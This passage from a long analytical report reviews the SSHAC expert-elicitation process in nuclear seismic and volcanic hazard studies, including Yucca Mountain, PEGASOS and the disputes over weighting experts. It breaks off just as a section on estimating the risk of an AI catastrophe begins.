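| Correct | The documentation contains a nontechnical error | No SSHAC study, but a documented correction |
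| Refine | A regional study needs more detail for one site | Level 2 or 3 |
| Revise | New information affects only some parts of the study | Level 2 or 3 |
| Replace | Many parts need changing, or the changes greatly affect the hazard or the study's defensibility | Level 3 or 4 |

This spares a sponsor from repeating a large study whenever someone publishes a new paper. But a difference between the studies may come from the small Level 1 team's judgment rather than from new evidence, and NRC gives no explicit rule for how large a difference must be to be significant. The last two points of comparison also bring in the design and safety thresholds that the process tries to keep evaluators from considering. They help a regulator focus on changes that affect safety, but they could also encourage an owner to keep an outdated study because the plant still meets its targets.

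According to a filing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, PG&E updated its seismic assessment of Diablo Canyon in response to a 2022 California law to extend the plant's operation. PG&E (2025) describes how TI teams reviewed the 2015 study, looked for new information, and judged its relevance and quality, overseen by a participatory peer review panel.

A separate state body, California's Independent Peer Review Panel (IPRP), also examined the update and disputed the weights themselves. It objected to the evidence for how fast the two sides of the Hosgri fault, just offshore, slide past each other. IPRP (2026) preferred a rate of 2.6 millimeters a year from one recent study, and recommended giving much less weight to estimates from other sites because their data were poor or very uncertain. PG&E replied that it had tested the higher average rate, and that the ground motion used to assess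 the plant was then 3% stronger than in its 2015 model. In its earlier report on the update, IPRP had asked for a new ranking of the revised inputs by their effect on the hazard, which would show whether other disputed weights matter more than this one.

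## What completed studies produced and what they cost

Before the SSHAC process existed, the NRC combined experts' probability distributions in NUREG-1150, its December 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants. Later studies used more elaborate procedures to answer narrower questions, and most took three or four years.

### Severe accidents at five reactors

NUREG-1150 replaced the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC had once told its staff not to use. The study's analysts had calculated that severe damage to a reactor core was much more likely than engineers believed, but would injure or kill far fewer people. According to a review by nine specialists enclosed with *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990), an outside group found the method fundamentally sound but thought the analysts had probably understated their uncertainty, and the NRC in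 effect rejected the study. The NRC reversed that decision after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was of the type the study had rated most probable for a similar reactor.

The new study therefore needed to treat uncertainty better. Its summary volume, NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, covers the frequency of core damage, the response of the containment building, the escape of radioactive material and the harm to the public. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the analysts responded to criticism by developing a new procedure for consulting experts. They used it only for the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk, such as how much hydrogen a melting core would produce. The experts on each panel prepared their own analyses and discussed them, and then each gave a separate probability distribution. The project staff averaged these distributions with equal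 weights.

For each issue in its volume on events inside the reactor vessel, NRC published the experts' reasons, the steps its staff took to combine their answers, the combined distribution and a summary of each expert's elicitation. A reader who objects to the equal weights used in the averages can therefore try others. Readers of a Level 3 SSHAC study can't do this, because its evaluators agree on one shared logic tree.

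The analysts included earthquakes and fires at only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For earthquakes, they reported separate results for the rival Livermore and EPRI hazard curves instead of averaging them. This kept the disagreement visible but left readers to decide which results to believe.

The NRC substantially changed both the study's analysis and its report in response to comments on the first draft (February 1987). Two committees reviewed the second draft (June 1989) and recommended publishing it without major reanalysis. By then the results had affected one plant. Taylor told the commissioners that the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois had committed to changes that would make some important accident sequences less frequent, so the staff had to revise the Zion results before publication.

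George Apostolakis, one of the nine reviewers, later sat on the SSHAC committee. Norman Rasmussen, another reviewer, had directed the 1975 study and later joined the National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work.

### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in a region with several small, young volcanoes. It needed to know how often a dike, a sheet of magma rising through the rock, would cut through the repository. A team led by a TFI chose ten experts from 70 candidates. Over three years, the experts attended workshops and went on two field trips, and they had about 15 years of data from earlier fieldwork. The team finished in 1996, a year before the SSHAC guidelines came out, but Hanks and colleagues class the work as Level 4.

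Each expert built a separate logic tree, with branches for questions such as how far back to count eruptions, how many volcanoes might lie hidden under sediment, how eruptions cluster and how long dikes can be. Analysts divided the region into squares one kilometer across. For each square, they multiplied the rate of volcanic events by the chance that an event there would send a dike through the repository, then added up the products. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* reports each expert's results by name, shown below as the expected number of intersections per billion years.

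| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09 to 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7 to 18 |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 1.0 to 15 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3 to 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.7 to 35 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
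| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.5 to 49 |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest, but no single expert's estimate dominates the combined figure. Thompson's contributes 23% of it, and leaving Thompson out would lower it only to 12.5. Leaving out Duffield would raise it to 16. Duffield relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and assumed future ones would occur only in Crater Flat, a nearby basin. Weighting the experts equally caused little trouble here because several gave estimates near the top of the range.

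Disagreement between experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance, and the rest came from uncertainty within each expert's tree. The largest part of that uncertainty was statistical, and more debate would not have reduced it much, because the region has had too few eruptions for anyone to estimate their rate precisely.

The combined mean still affected what the Department had to analyze. Federal rules let it leave an event out of its safety analysis if the event had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, which is 10 per billion years. The combined mean for volcanic disruption was 15 per billion years, just above the cutoff, so the Department had to model what would happen if magma reached the waste. Four of the ten experts had means below 10, and if the Department had consulted only one of those four, it could have left volcanic disruption out.

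The analysts tested whether a different panel would have given a different answer. They recalculated the result for every possible smaller group, including all 252 groups of five, and found that the mean varied relatively little for groups of more than five. They also simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, allowing repeats. The means in the table imply that about 90% of panels drawn this way would give a combined mean between roughly 9 and 20 per billion years. The analysts concluded that repeating the whole study would not change the result significantly.

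That conclusion depends on the ten being representative of all qualified experts. The simulated panels contained only people who had seen the same data and attended the same workshops, so the test could not reveal an error they all shared. The test also leaves some doubt about the cutoff, because a panel at the low end of that range would have put the mean just below 10.

### New data and a new panel

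A magnetic survey in 1999 suggested that more volcanoes might lie buried near the site than the experts had allowed for. In 2004 the Department convened a new panel of eight experts and paid for a more detailed survey and for drilling and dating the buried rock. The panel made completely new assessments under the same TFI team. The update took four years, including a one-year pause for drilling.

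The drilling largely settled the original concern. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), most of the buried volcanic rock dated from the Miocene, which ended more than five million years ago. The youngest buried volcanoes were about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of the mountain. But the experts' combined distribution widened, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about 0.6 and 100 per billion years. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. The experts had considered a broader range of models for where and when eruptions occur, partly because of the new data.

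The similar mean is better evidence of stability than the simulated panels, because real people started again with new information. It is not an independent check, though, because the same people led both studies. The upper limit doubled, which suggests that the 1996 panel was somewhat overconfident about how bad the hazard could be.

Documents written between the two studies give the 1996 mean as 16 or 17 instead of 15. *Aspects of Igneous Activity Significant to a Repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Cline, Perry and Krier) gives 17, recalculated for a changed repository layout.

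The Department declared the project "unworkable" in 2010, for reasons unrelated to these estimates. The NRC's staff nevertheless finished reviewing how safe the repository would be after closure. *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says* (Dillon, 2014) reports that they found it met the requirements. Their finding did not authorize construction. A licensing decision would also need more funding, an environmental supplement, hearings and a review by the commissioners, according to an NRC statement reposted by beSpacific.

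### Shaking without an upper limit

The Department also ran a four-year Level 4 study of earthquakes at Yucca Mountain, which finished in 1998. Six teams of three experts assessed the seismic sources, and seven experts working individually assessed ground motion. The source teams visited faults. The ground-motion experts used recordings from around the world and from the site, computer simulations, and measurements of underground nuclear explosions at the neighboring Nevada Test Site.

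The hazard curves became a problem when analysts extended them to an annual frequency of 1 in 100 million (10 per billion years), the same cutoff that applied to volcanoes. Hanks and colleagues describe the resulting ground motions as "extremely large". The motions were that large mostly because ground-motion models assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit.

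Suppose that a nearby fault produces a large earthquake once in 10,000 years, that the median shaking at the site is 0.3g and that the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.6. One in 100 of these earthquakes exceeds the level of shaking that has an annual frequency of 1 in a million. That level is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, or 0.3 × e^(2.33 × 0.6) = 1.2g. For a frequency of 1 in 100 million, the level is the one that one in 10,000 exceeds, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the median, or 2.8g. At 1 in 10 billion, it is 5.2g. The calculated shaking keeps growing as the frequency falls, even if rock cannot transmit shaking that strong.

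Disagreement between experts makes this worse. If another expert puts the standard deviation at 0.7, their estimated frequency of shaking above 2.8g is about seven times as high, although the two experts agree on the median and would differ much less about ordinary shaking. At such low frequencies, the mean hazard depends mostly on the experts who expect the most scatter.

The Department responded with a five-year research program on extreme ground motion. Its scientists studied how much shaking rock can transmit, and looked for fragile geological structures that very strong shaking would have destroyed. The Department used limits on ground motion in its 2008 safety report for the repository. By then, the experts for PEGASOS, the Swiss study, had added maximum ground motions to their models.

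The SSHAC process did not prevent this problem. The experts had reasonably described the scatter in recordings, but those recordings contained almost no information about the one earthquake in 10,000. Physical evidence about the upper limit did help.

### One source model for the central and eastern United States

The NRC and EPRI, which had earlier paid for rival studies, joined the Department of Energy in sponsoring a Level 3 study of all the seismic sources in the central and eastern United States. The study ran from April 2008 to December 2011. A TI team of about 15 seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts built the model and took joint responsibility for the result.

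Before the first workshop, the project's staff assembled a database of the region's geology and merged several regional earthquake catalogs, which had used different magnitude scales, into one with a uniform scale. This removed a source of accidental disagreement. The team then held the usual three workshops. Hanks and colleagues had reported in 2009 that the project would finish in September 2010, but it finished about 15 months late.

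The model covers only earthquake sources, and analysts deal with ground motion and each plant's soil and rock separately. This saves money when many sites share a region, because a sponsor pays once for a large regional study and each site then needs only a smaller refinement.

The new source model soon proved useful. In March 2012, three months after the team finished it, the NRC asked US reactor licensees to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard in light of the Fukushima accident. Operators in the central and eastern states combined the source model with an updated EPRI ground-motion model and submitted their results by March 2014. The NRC compared each plant's new ground-motion estimate with its original design. Where the new estimate was higher at the vibration frequencies most important to structures and equipment, roughly 1 to 10 cycles a second, the operator generally had to evaluate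 the plant's seismic risk in more detail. The source model thus helped the NRC identify which plants needed more work, but it was not enough on its own to determine whether a plant was safe.

A shared source model can hide errors. Disagreement between the Livermore and EPRI studies had exposed weaknesses in both, but hazard estimates for plants that share a model will assume the same sources even if the model is wrong. If the model omits a source, the estimates for every plant near that source would be affected.

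### Western sites

Plants in the western states could not use this model, so their operators needed new studies. The Hanford site in Washington State holds large amounts of nuclear waste as well as the Columbia power reactor. The Department of Energy, which runs Hanford, and Energy Northwest, which runs the reactor, jointly paid for a Level 3 study that lasted from 2012 to 2014. It could serve both the reactor and the waste facilities, but each facility still needed calculations for its own ground conditions.

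Diablo Canyon in California had a longer history of such work. PG&E's first large seismic study of the plant, finished in 1988, included workshops, field trips, debate among experts and extensive peer review, and Hanks and colleagues consider it comparable to a Level 3 study. For the post-Fukushima study, PG&E ran its own Level 3 project on the faults around the plant but shared a ground-motion project with the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The NRC then took 21 months to accept the hazard estimate. A sponsor therefore has to schedule time for the regulator's questions as well as for the study.

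### A lighter study in Britain

The company building Hinkley Point C in England, the first new British nuclear plant since 1995, did not want to wait for a Level 3 study. British regulators set goals and let operators choose and justify a method. The company's consultants designed what they call an "enhanced" Level 2 study, which Aldama-Bustos, Tromans and colleagues describe in *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment*. The study took 21 months and cost considerably less than a Level 3 study, and the regulator approved it.

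The team saved the most by interviewing 11 outside experts separately, often by video, instead of bringing them together to argue. Each expert approved a written summary of the interview, and the reviewers read the summaries. Experts sometimes learned what others had said, but only through the team. Separate interviews are much easier to schedule, but they give experts less chance to find weak points in each other's arguments. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues report that the experts mostly gave similar judgments, so the study was a weak test of whether separate interviews work when experts seriously disagree.

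The study had only two main peer reviewers, though the NRC considers five ideal for Level 3. The reviewers talked to the team more often than usual and brought in three of the outside experts to help at workshops. Some of these experts had already advised the team, so they were partly reviewing work they had contributed to. The team limited the experts to commenting on whole models, but acknowledged that it would have been better to use people who had not advised it.

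The team saved less on checking and documentation. Two groups calculated the hazard independently with different software, and their annual frequencies usually differed by less than 1% and never by more than 5%. The consultants wrote 19 technical reports in four tiers, from an executive summary down to the data, and delivered them in stages so the regulator could start reviewing early.

Most of the authors worked on the study and one worked for the plant's developer, so they had reasons to present it favorably. They say that earlier studies of the site, existing knowledge of British earthquakes and completed ground investigations helped keep it short. A team starting with less information might have needed more than 21 months, even with the same procedure.

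### Time and money

NRC and Aldama-Bustos and colleagues rank the costs of different levels but give no dollar amounts. The last column of the table shows their rankings for each type of study, not what any particular project spent.

| Study | Type | Who made the judgments | Duration | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain volcanoes, 1996 | Level 4 | 10 individuals | 3 years | Somewhat above Level 3 |
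| Yucca Mountain earthquakes, 1998 | Level 4 | 6 teams of 3, plus 7 individuals | 4 years | Somewhat above Level 3 |
| Yucca Mountain volcano update, 2008 | Level 4 | 8 individuals | 4 years, with 1 for drilling | Somewhat above Level 3, plus new fieldwork |
| EPRI ground motion, 2004 | Level 3 | A team of 3 | 4 years | Significantly above Level 2 |
| Central and eastern US sources, 2011 | Level 3 | A team of about 15 | 3 years 8 months | Significantly above Level 2, shared by three sponsors |
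| Hinkley Point C | Enhanced Level 2 | The consultants' team, advised by 11 experts | 21 months | Between Levels 2 and 3 |

Aldama-Bustos and colleagues put the typical duration of a Level 2 study at 6 to 12 months and of a Level 3 study at 30 months or more. The completed Level 3 studies in the table took about as long as the Level 4 ones. EPRI chose Level 3 for its 2004 study partly to avoid the high cost of Level 4, but by 2018 NRC described Level 4 as only somewhat more expensive than Level 3, mainly because the TFI has to meet each expert or team separately.

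Much of the cost comes from bringing busy people together in person several times. Hanks and colleagues recommend fixing the whole schedule before a project begins, getting the experts to commit to it, and collecting data and running early calculations before the formal process starts. Computing was also a burden, because some logic trees had around 10²⁰ combinations of branches. Years after the Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS studies ended, analysts built simplified models that cut calculation times by a factor of about 100. Because this came so late, the original experts never confirmed that the simplified models still represented their views.

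Pressure to finish studies faster has grown. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed licensing deadlines, with no more than 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. A typical Level 3 study takes longer than that, so an applicant would have to do most of the work before applying, refine an existing regional model or persuade the NRC to accept a less extensive study.

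## Whether the results can be tested

NRC admits that no quantitative test can show whether a SSHAC study has succeeded, so a regulator has to judge it by how the evaluators did the work and by the review panel's closure letter.

The argument that the process works is partly circular. The panel judges a distribution by whether the evaluators justified it, and practitioners cite accepted studies as evidence that the process works. Neither step requires anyone to compare the result with observed earthquakes. If evaluators followed every rule but shared a mistaken assumption, the panel could still issue a closure letter.

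A defender can reply that people trust many procedures they can't check this way. A court rarely learns for sure whether its verdict was correct, but it is less likely to make some mistakes if it hears both sides. Similarly, correcting Livermore's treatment of the linked constants a and b was a good reason to trust its new estimates more, even though the true hazard was still unknown. This argument is reasonable for errors that someone knows how to look for, but not for errors that nobody suspects.

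### What PEGASOS found

The fullest public argument about testing a SSHAC result concerns PEGASOS, the Level 4 study of Switzerland's four nuclear plant sites. In 1998 the Swiss regulator, then called HSK and now ENSI, decided that the existing hazard estimates needed updating. Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) describe the resulting study in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. Four teams modeled the earthquake sources, five experts modeled ground motion on rock, and another panel assessed how the ground at each site changes the shaking. Norman Abrahamson and Kevin Coppersmith were the TFIs, and the project weighted the experts equally.

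The results were very uncertain. At the level of ground motion on rock with a mean annual frequency of exceedance of 1 in 10,000, the 85th percentile of the estimated frequency was 20 times the 15th. At Yucca Mountain, the corresponding factor was 30. If the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, a factor of 20 puts the mean at about 2.8 times the median.

Most of the uncertainty came from the median ground-motion models. Small Swiss earthquakes had produced weaker shaking than similar earthquakes elsewhere in Europe, and the experts had to judge whether large ones would too. They could not settle this from recordings of small earthquakes, and there were no Swiss recordings of large ones.

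PEGASOS also gave different results from older studies of the same plants. Abrahamson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the older studies not properly accounting for random scatter in ground motion. Once they corrected for this, the old and new results were comparable.

They also report that uncertainty within each expert's model contributed more to the total uncertainty than disagreement between experts did. They call this a positive result because it suggests that each expert had considered other people's views. It does show that the experts had not simply defended narrow positions, but not that their ranges included the true values.

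### The dispute over PEGASOS

The best-known critic was Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, one of the four in the study. In his lecture *Expert Judgement Methods* (2005), he said that PEGASOS had failed to provide results meaningful for decisions. He thought the SSHAC process produced such flat probability distributions that a decision maker would be like Buridan's ass, which starved between two bales of hay because it could not choose. If so, he argued, a plant might as well ask experts for an upper and lower limit and treat everything in between as equally likely.

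His illustration was a distribution for how often an earthquake would cause a large early release of radioactive material at Gösgen. It came from the plant's 2001 risk model, not from PEGASOS, and it included only the scatter in ground-motion data. It therefore shows that wide distributions are hard to use, but not that the PEGASOS distribution was too wide. If experts know that little, a narrower distribution would be easier to use but less accurate.

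His stronger argument was about evidence. He adopted five principles from Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology:

- Other scientists must be able to reproduce the calculations.
- Every probability must be traceable to a named person or institution.
- Experts' probabilities must in principle be open to empirical checks.
- The method must encourage experts to say what they really think.
- Experts must start out equal, until observations give a reason to prefer some of them.

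Klügel wrote that many people believing something is no indication that it is true. He wanted analysts to validate experts' judgments against observations and correct them when new evidence appeared. He also complained that PEGASOS had used a different reference rock from a similar study by the Swiss Seismological Service, which made the two studies hard to compare.

He developed the criticism in a journal article, *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005). Ten scientists, including both TFIs and several of the study's experts, replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They objected that what Klügel presented as validation was a set of other hazard calculations, which themselves rested on questionable assumptions.

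That is a fair objection, since a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. But defenders of the Swiss work later relied on agreement between two models, which by the same reasoning doesn't show that either is right.

Both sides had something at stake. Higher hazard estimates can cost a plant's owner a great deal of money, and many of the people who wrote the reply had worked on the study they were defending. But *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (Klügel, 2016) later described the experts as well-known earth scientists who had worked completely independently of the sponsors. The regulator, ENSI, viewed PEGASOS mostly favorably. It used the results to improve the plants' earthquake safety, but also suggested refinements that could reduce the substantial spread in the results.

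### A narrower range and a lower mean

The PEGASOS Refinement Project tried to reduce the spread with new data and better models. In *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013) compare the levels of shaking at the 95th and 5th percentiles. For vibrations above 5 cycles a second, at annual frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the ratio between these levels fell from nearly 6 in PEGASOS to about 3. These ratios can't be compared with the factor of 20 above, because that is a ratio of frequencies.

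Ground-motion models better suited to Swiss conditions reduced the uncertainty about shaking on rock. But new measurements of the soil at the plants increased the uncertainty about how the sites respond to shaking, because different measuring methods gave inconsistent results. The project's purpose was to reduce uncertainty, so it is somewhat reassuring that the experts let new data increase it here.

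ENSI found that the refined mean hazard estimates were generally lower than those from PEGASOS, while the medians were comparable in some cases. Much of the reduction seemed to come from the source model, which ENSI had rejected. ENSI therefore would not vouch for the new ranges, although it thought the project had probably reduced the uncertainty.

One of its objections was that the source teams disagreed too much. They had each estimated the largest possible earthquake in the zone containing the Leibstadt plant:

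| Source team | Distribution for the largest magnitude |
|---|---|
| A and B | More than 90% of the weight below 6.1 |
| C | Peaks at 7 |
| D | Starts at 6 |

Teams A and B gave less than a 10% chance that the true maximum is above 6.1, so they considered 7 unlikely, while team D ruled out 5.9. ENSI took the lack of overlap as a sign that the teams had not had enough feedback or discussion.

Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) replied in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP* that the four teams had drawn different zones, so their maximums were not strictly comparable. They also argued that a SSHAC study does not require teams to agree, and that one reason for having several teams is to see how much the answer depends on who gives it. Both points are reasonable, but comparing the teams' distributions is still a useful test because it doesn't require waiting for an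 earthquake. If two teams assessed the same quantity and their distributions barely overlap, at least one team was probably overconfident.

Abrahamson and Coppersmith called ENSI's criticisms unfounded and said that its reviewers had exceeded their role by offering their own technical interpretations. NRC's limit on what reviewers may judge makes the circularity worse, because reviewers who can't propose a different interpretation will find it hard to show that a well-documented model is wrong. ENSI did not face the same limit because, as the regulator, it had to decide whether to accept the results.

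The project's leaders offered two other reasons for confidence. The new medians agreed closely with those from PEGASOS, and the results were similar to those of a 2015 model by the Swiss Seismological Service. This agreement is only weak evidence that the studies are right, because the refinement project started from the PEGASOS source models, had some of the same leaders, and used an earthquake catalog compiled by the Seismological Service.

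### Scoring the experts

Cooke's method can test experts when nobody can test their final answer. The analyst asks them "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to experts who do well. Each expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every answer. If an expert's uncertainty is accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

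The analyst measures how far the actual shares, sᵢ, are from these expected shares, pᵢ:

I = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An expert's calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate percentiles would do at least as badly by chance. With N independent questions, it is approximately 1 − F(2NI), where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that of ten true values, two fall below the expert's 5th percentile, three in each of the two middle intervals and two above the 95th percentile. Then I is 0.31 and the calibration score is about 0.10. The same shares over 20 questions give a score of 0.006, because chance is less likely to produce so large a mismatch over more questions.

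An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the method also gives an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score.

Meng (2005) applied the method to PEGASOS in a Delft study, *Performance Based Experts Aggregation*. He had hoped to use real observations but concluded that this would require interviewing the experts again. They had supplied inputs to a hazard model, not predictions for particular earthquakes that could be checked against later recordings. Large earthquakes are also rare in Switzerland.

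So Meng used synthetic answers. He took 80 combinations of one source team, one ground-motion expert and one site-response expert, and treated each combination as an expert. He then drew the "true" levels of shaking at random from Frank Groen's separate computer model of Swiss earthquake hazard. Most of his tests used shaking with an annual frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, which is far too rare for anyone to observe.

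Performance weights did better than equal weights on these answers. In a test with five combinations and 15 answers, performance weights gave a calibration score of 0.50, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. They also gave about twice the information. In a test with all 80 combinations and 35 answers, the calibration scores were 0.37 for performance weights and 0.00002 for equal weights.

These scores say little about who was right about Switzerland, for several reasons:

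- Meng used the same answers to set the weights and to score the result, which gives performance weights a built-in advantage.
- The true values came from another model. When he linked some of that model's inputs, using assumptions he called optimistic, the synthetic shaking fell sharply. In one example it went from 0.98g to 0.19g, and the calibration scores of all the combinations he tested fell almost to zero.
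- The scores varied a lot by chance. Over six sets of 15 answers, the best of five combinations had calibration scores from 0.008 to 0.37. In three of the six sets it received all the weight.
- Groen's model left out the effect of soil. Meng tried to limit the problem by choosing strong shaking, for which soil seemed to matter less. But the four combinations that shared all the weight in the largest test had the same site-response expert. That expert may have scored well partly because his model happened to resemble one without soil.

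Meng's study shows that the choice of weights could have changed the PEGASOS results, but it does not show which weights would have made them more accurate. He recommended collecting real observations and interviewing the experts again.

Other fields provide better evidence for Cooke's method. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring. Robert Clemen had criticized this kind of comparison in 2008, so they also set the weights with some of the questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information.

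The advantage of performance weights is real, but most of it came from narrower distributions. On the questions held back for scoring, performance weights gave somewhat worse calibration than equal weights. A nuclear regulator may care more about whether the range includes the truth than about how narrow it is, so it might reasonably prefer equal weights even if performance weights score better overall.

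The other main objection is that the seed questions may not be relevant enough. Seed questions for earthquake experts would have to concern small or moderate earthquakes, because only those happen often enough. An expert who predicts them well may be no better than others at predicting shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years. The method works best when the seed questions require the same kind of judgment as the question that matters, and nobody can fully check whether they do when that question is about very rare events.

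### What observations can check

Observations can test parts of a hazard model even when they can't test the final curve.

| Observation | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake catalogs | Yearly numbers of small and moderate earthquakes | Rates of the largest earthquakes |
| Recordings of shaking | Median and scatter at recorded magnitudes and distances | Extreme shaking close to large earthquakes |
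| Trenches dug across faults | Dates and rough sizes of large prehistoric earthquakes | Faults that nobody has found |
| Records of historical damage | Total hazard from moderate shaking over centuries | Rarer shaking, and the strength of old buildings |
| Fragile rocks | An upper limit on the total hazard since the rock became fragile | Which branch of the tree is too high, and whether the total is too low |

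Testing the rare end of the curve directly takes a very large amount of data. Suppose that 100 sites each have instruments for 50 years, and that a model estimates the level of shaking that each site will exceed with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000. If the model is right, the expected number of exceedances across all the sites is 0.5. If the true frequency is three times as high, there is a 22% chance of seeing none. Real sites provide even less information, because one earthquake can shake many of them at once.

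Fragile rocks cover much longer periods. Strong shaking would topple some precariously balanced boulders, and geologists can estimate how long they have stood that way. Suppose a boulder has stood for 10,000 years and would fall at 0.5g. If one branch of a logic tree gives that shaking an annual frequency of 1 in 1,000, the boulder's chance of surviving was e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. On a branch with a frequency of 1 in 20,000, it was 61%. If the two branches began with equal weights, the boulder's survival would reduce the weight of the higher-frequency branch to almost zero.

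Anna Rood and colleagues applied this approach in 2020 to rocks on the coast near Diablo Canyon. Discarding the hazard estimates that were inconsistent with the rocks still standing lowered the average estimate and cut the uncertainty by about half. But a standing rock can only show that an estimate is too high. Geologists also have to estimate its age and the shaking it could withstand, and they may study rocks that survived by luck while overlooking ones that fell.

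Evidence from prehistoric earthquakes can be just as hard to interpret. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 struck Basel in 1356, and trench studies suggested three to five earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7.0 in the region over thousands of years. ENSI criticized the refinement project's teams for using source models that did not fit this evidence. Abrahamson and Coppersmith replied that the teams had considered it and that most had found it too unreliable to determine the rate of large earthquakes. Those teams included the central estimates from the trench studies but also gave significant weight to lower rates based on the historical record. The trench studies could not settle the dispute until the experts agreed on how to interpret them.

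### One earthquake at North Anna

On August 23, 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Mineral, Virginia, about 18 km from the two reactors at the North Anna plant. Both reactors shut down automatically, and the plant lost outside power. Engineers had designed the plant's structures that sit on rock for a peak acceleration of 0.12g, but instruments at the base of one containment building recorded about 0.26g. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC let the reactors restart in November.

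North Anna's design level came from the older deterministic approach and had no stated frequency, so the earthquake did not disprove a SSHAC study or any other probabilistic estimate. The strong shaking was brief, and the lack of serious damage shows that the plant could withstand more shaking of this kind than its designers had assumed, not that the design level was right.

Even if the design level had come with a frequency, a single exceedance would have been hard to interpret. If that frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year at every US plant, the chance of at least one exceedance across 65 sites over 30 years (about 2,000 site-years) would be 18%, so seeing one would not be very surprising.

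For North Anna alone, the chance over 30 years would be only 0.3%, or about 3% if the true frequency there were 1 in 1,000. The exceedance would therefore raise the odds of the higher frequency at North Anna about tenfold. It would be much weaker evidence that the analysts' method had underestimated the hazard tenfold at every site. The chance of exactly one exceedance among all the plants is 16% at the lower frequency and 27% at the higher one, so those odds would rise by a factor of only 1.7.

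### Errors that all the experts share

Weighting can reduce the effect of one expert's mistake, but not of a mistake they all make. Suppose each expert's estimate is T + c + eᵢ, where T is the true value, c is an error they all share and eᵢ is the expert's own error. With weights wᵢ that add up to one, the combined estimate is

T + c + Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ

Better weights can shrink the last term, but c stays the same however the experts are weighted, even if the weights are based on performance. Seed questions would reveal c only if it also affected the experts' answers to them.

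The refinement project's earthquake catalog shows how such an error could arise. All four source teams used it. The Swiss Seismological Service had applied a new conversion to put every earthquake on the same magnitude scale, which lowered magnitudes above 4 by 0.1 compared with the old catalog. With a typical b-value of 1, that reduces the estimated number of earthquakes above any given magnitude by about 21%. The project attributed the change in the sources' contribution to the hazard entirely to this shift.

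ENSI considered the shift poorly supported. The conversion relied mostly on small earthquakes, and there were few data above magnitude 4, where the shift mattered most. ENSI wanted the logic tree to include alternative catalogs, so that doubt about the conversion would widen the range.

Abrahamson and Coppersmith answered that the new catalog had replaced the old one, and that giving weight to outdated data was not a defensible way to express uncertainty. The teams had instead allowed for uncertainty in the magnitude of each earthquake. Abrahamson and Coppersmith were right that an outdated catalog is a poor alternative. However, independent errors in individual magnitudes partly cancel out over a catalog, while an error in the conversion shifts all the magnitudes in the same direction. A branch with a different conversion would have represented uncertainty about the conversion without using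 the old data.

The older Swiss studies made a more serious error of this kind by not properly accounting for the scatter in ground motion. Recordings of real earthquakes revealed the scatter, and analysts could then include it in the calculation. Comparing the studies with one another or changing the weights of their models would not have corrected the error.

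## How the risk of an AI catastrophe is estimated now

Rival AI developers would have to state their views in comparable terms before they could use anything like the SSHAC process. Each would need to give a catastrophe estimate, meaning the probability that a defined step leads to a defined AI-caused catastrophe within a defined period. Developers mostly publish capability thresholds and verbal ratings instead. Most of the available probabilities come from outside researchers, who define catastrophe in very different ways.

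### Thresholds and verbal ratings

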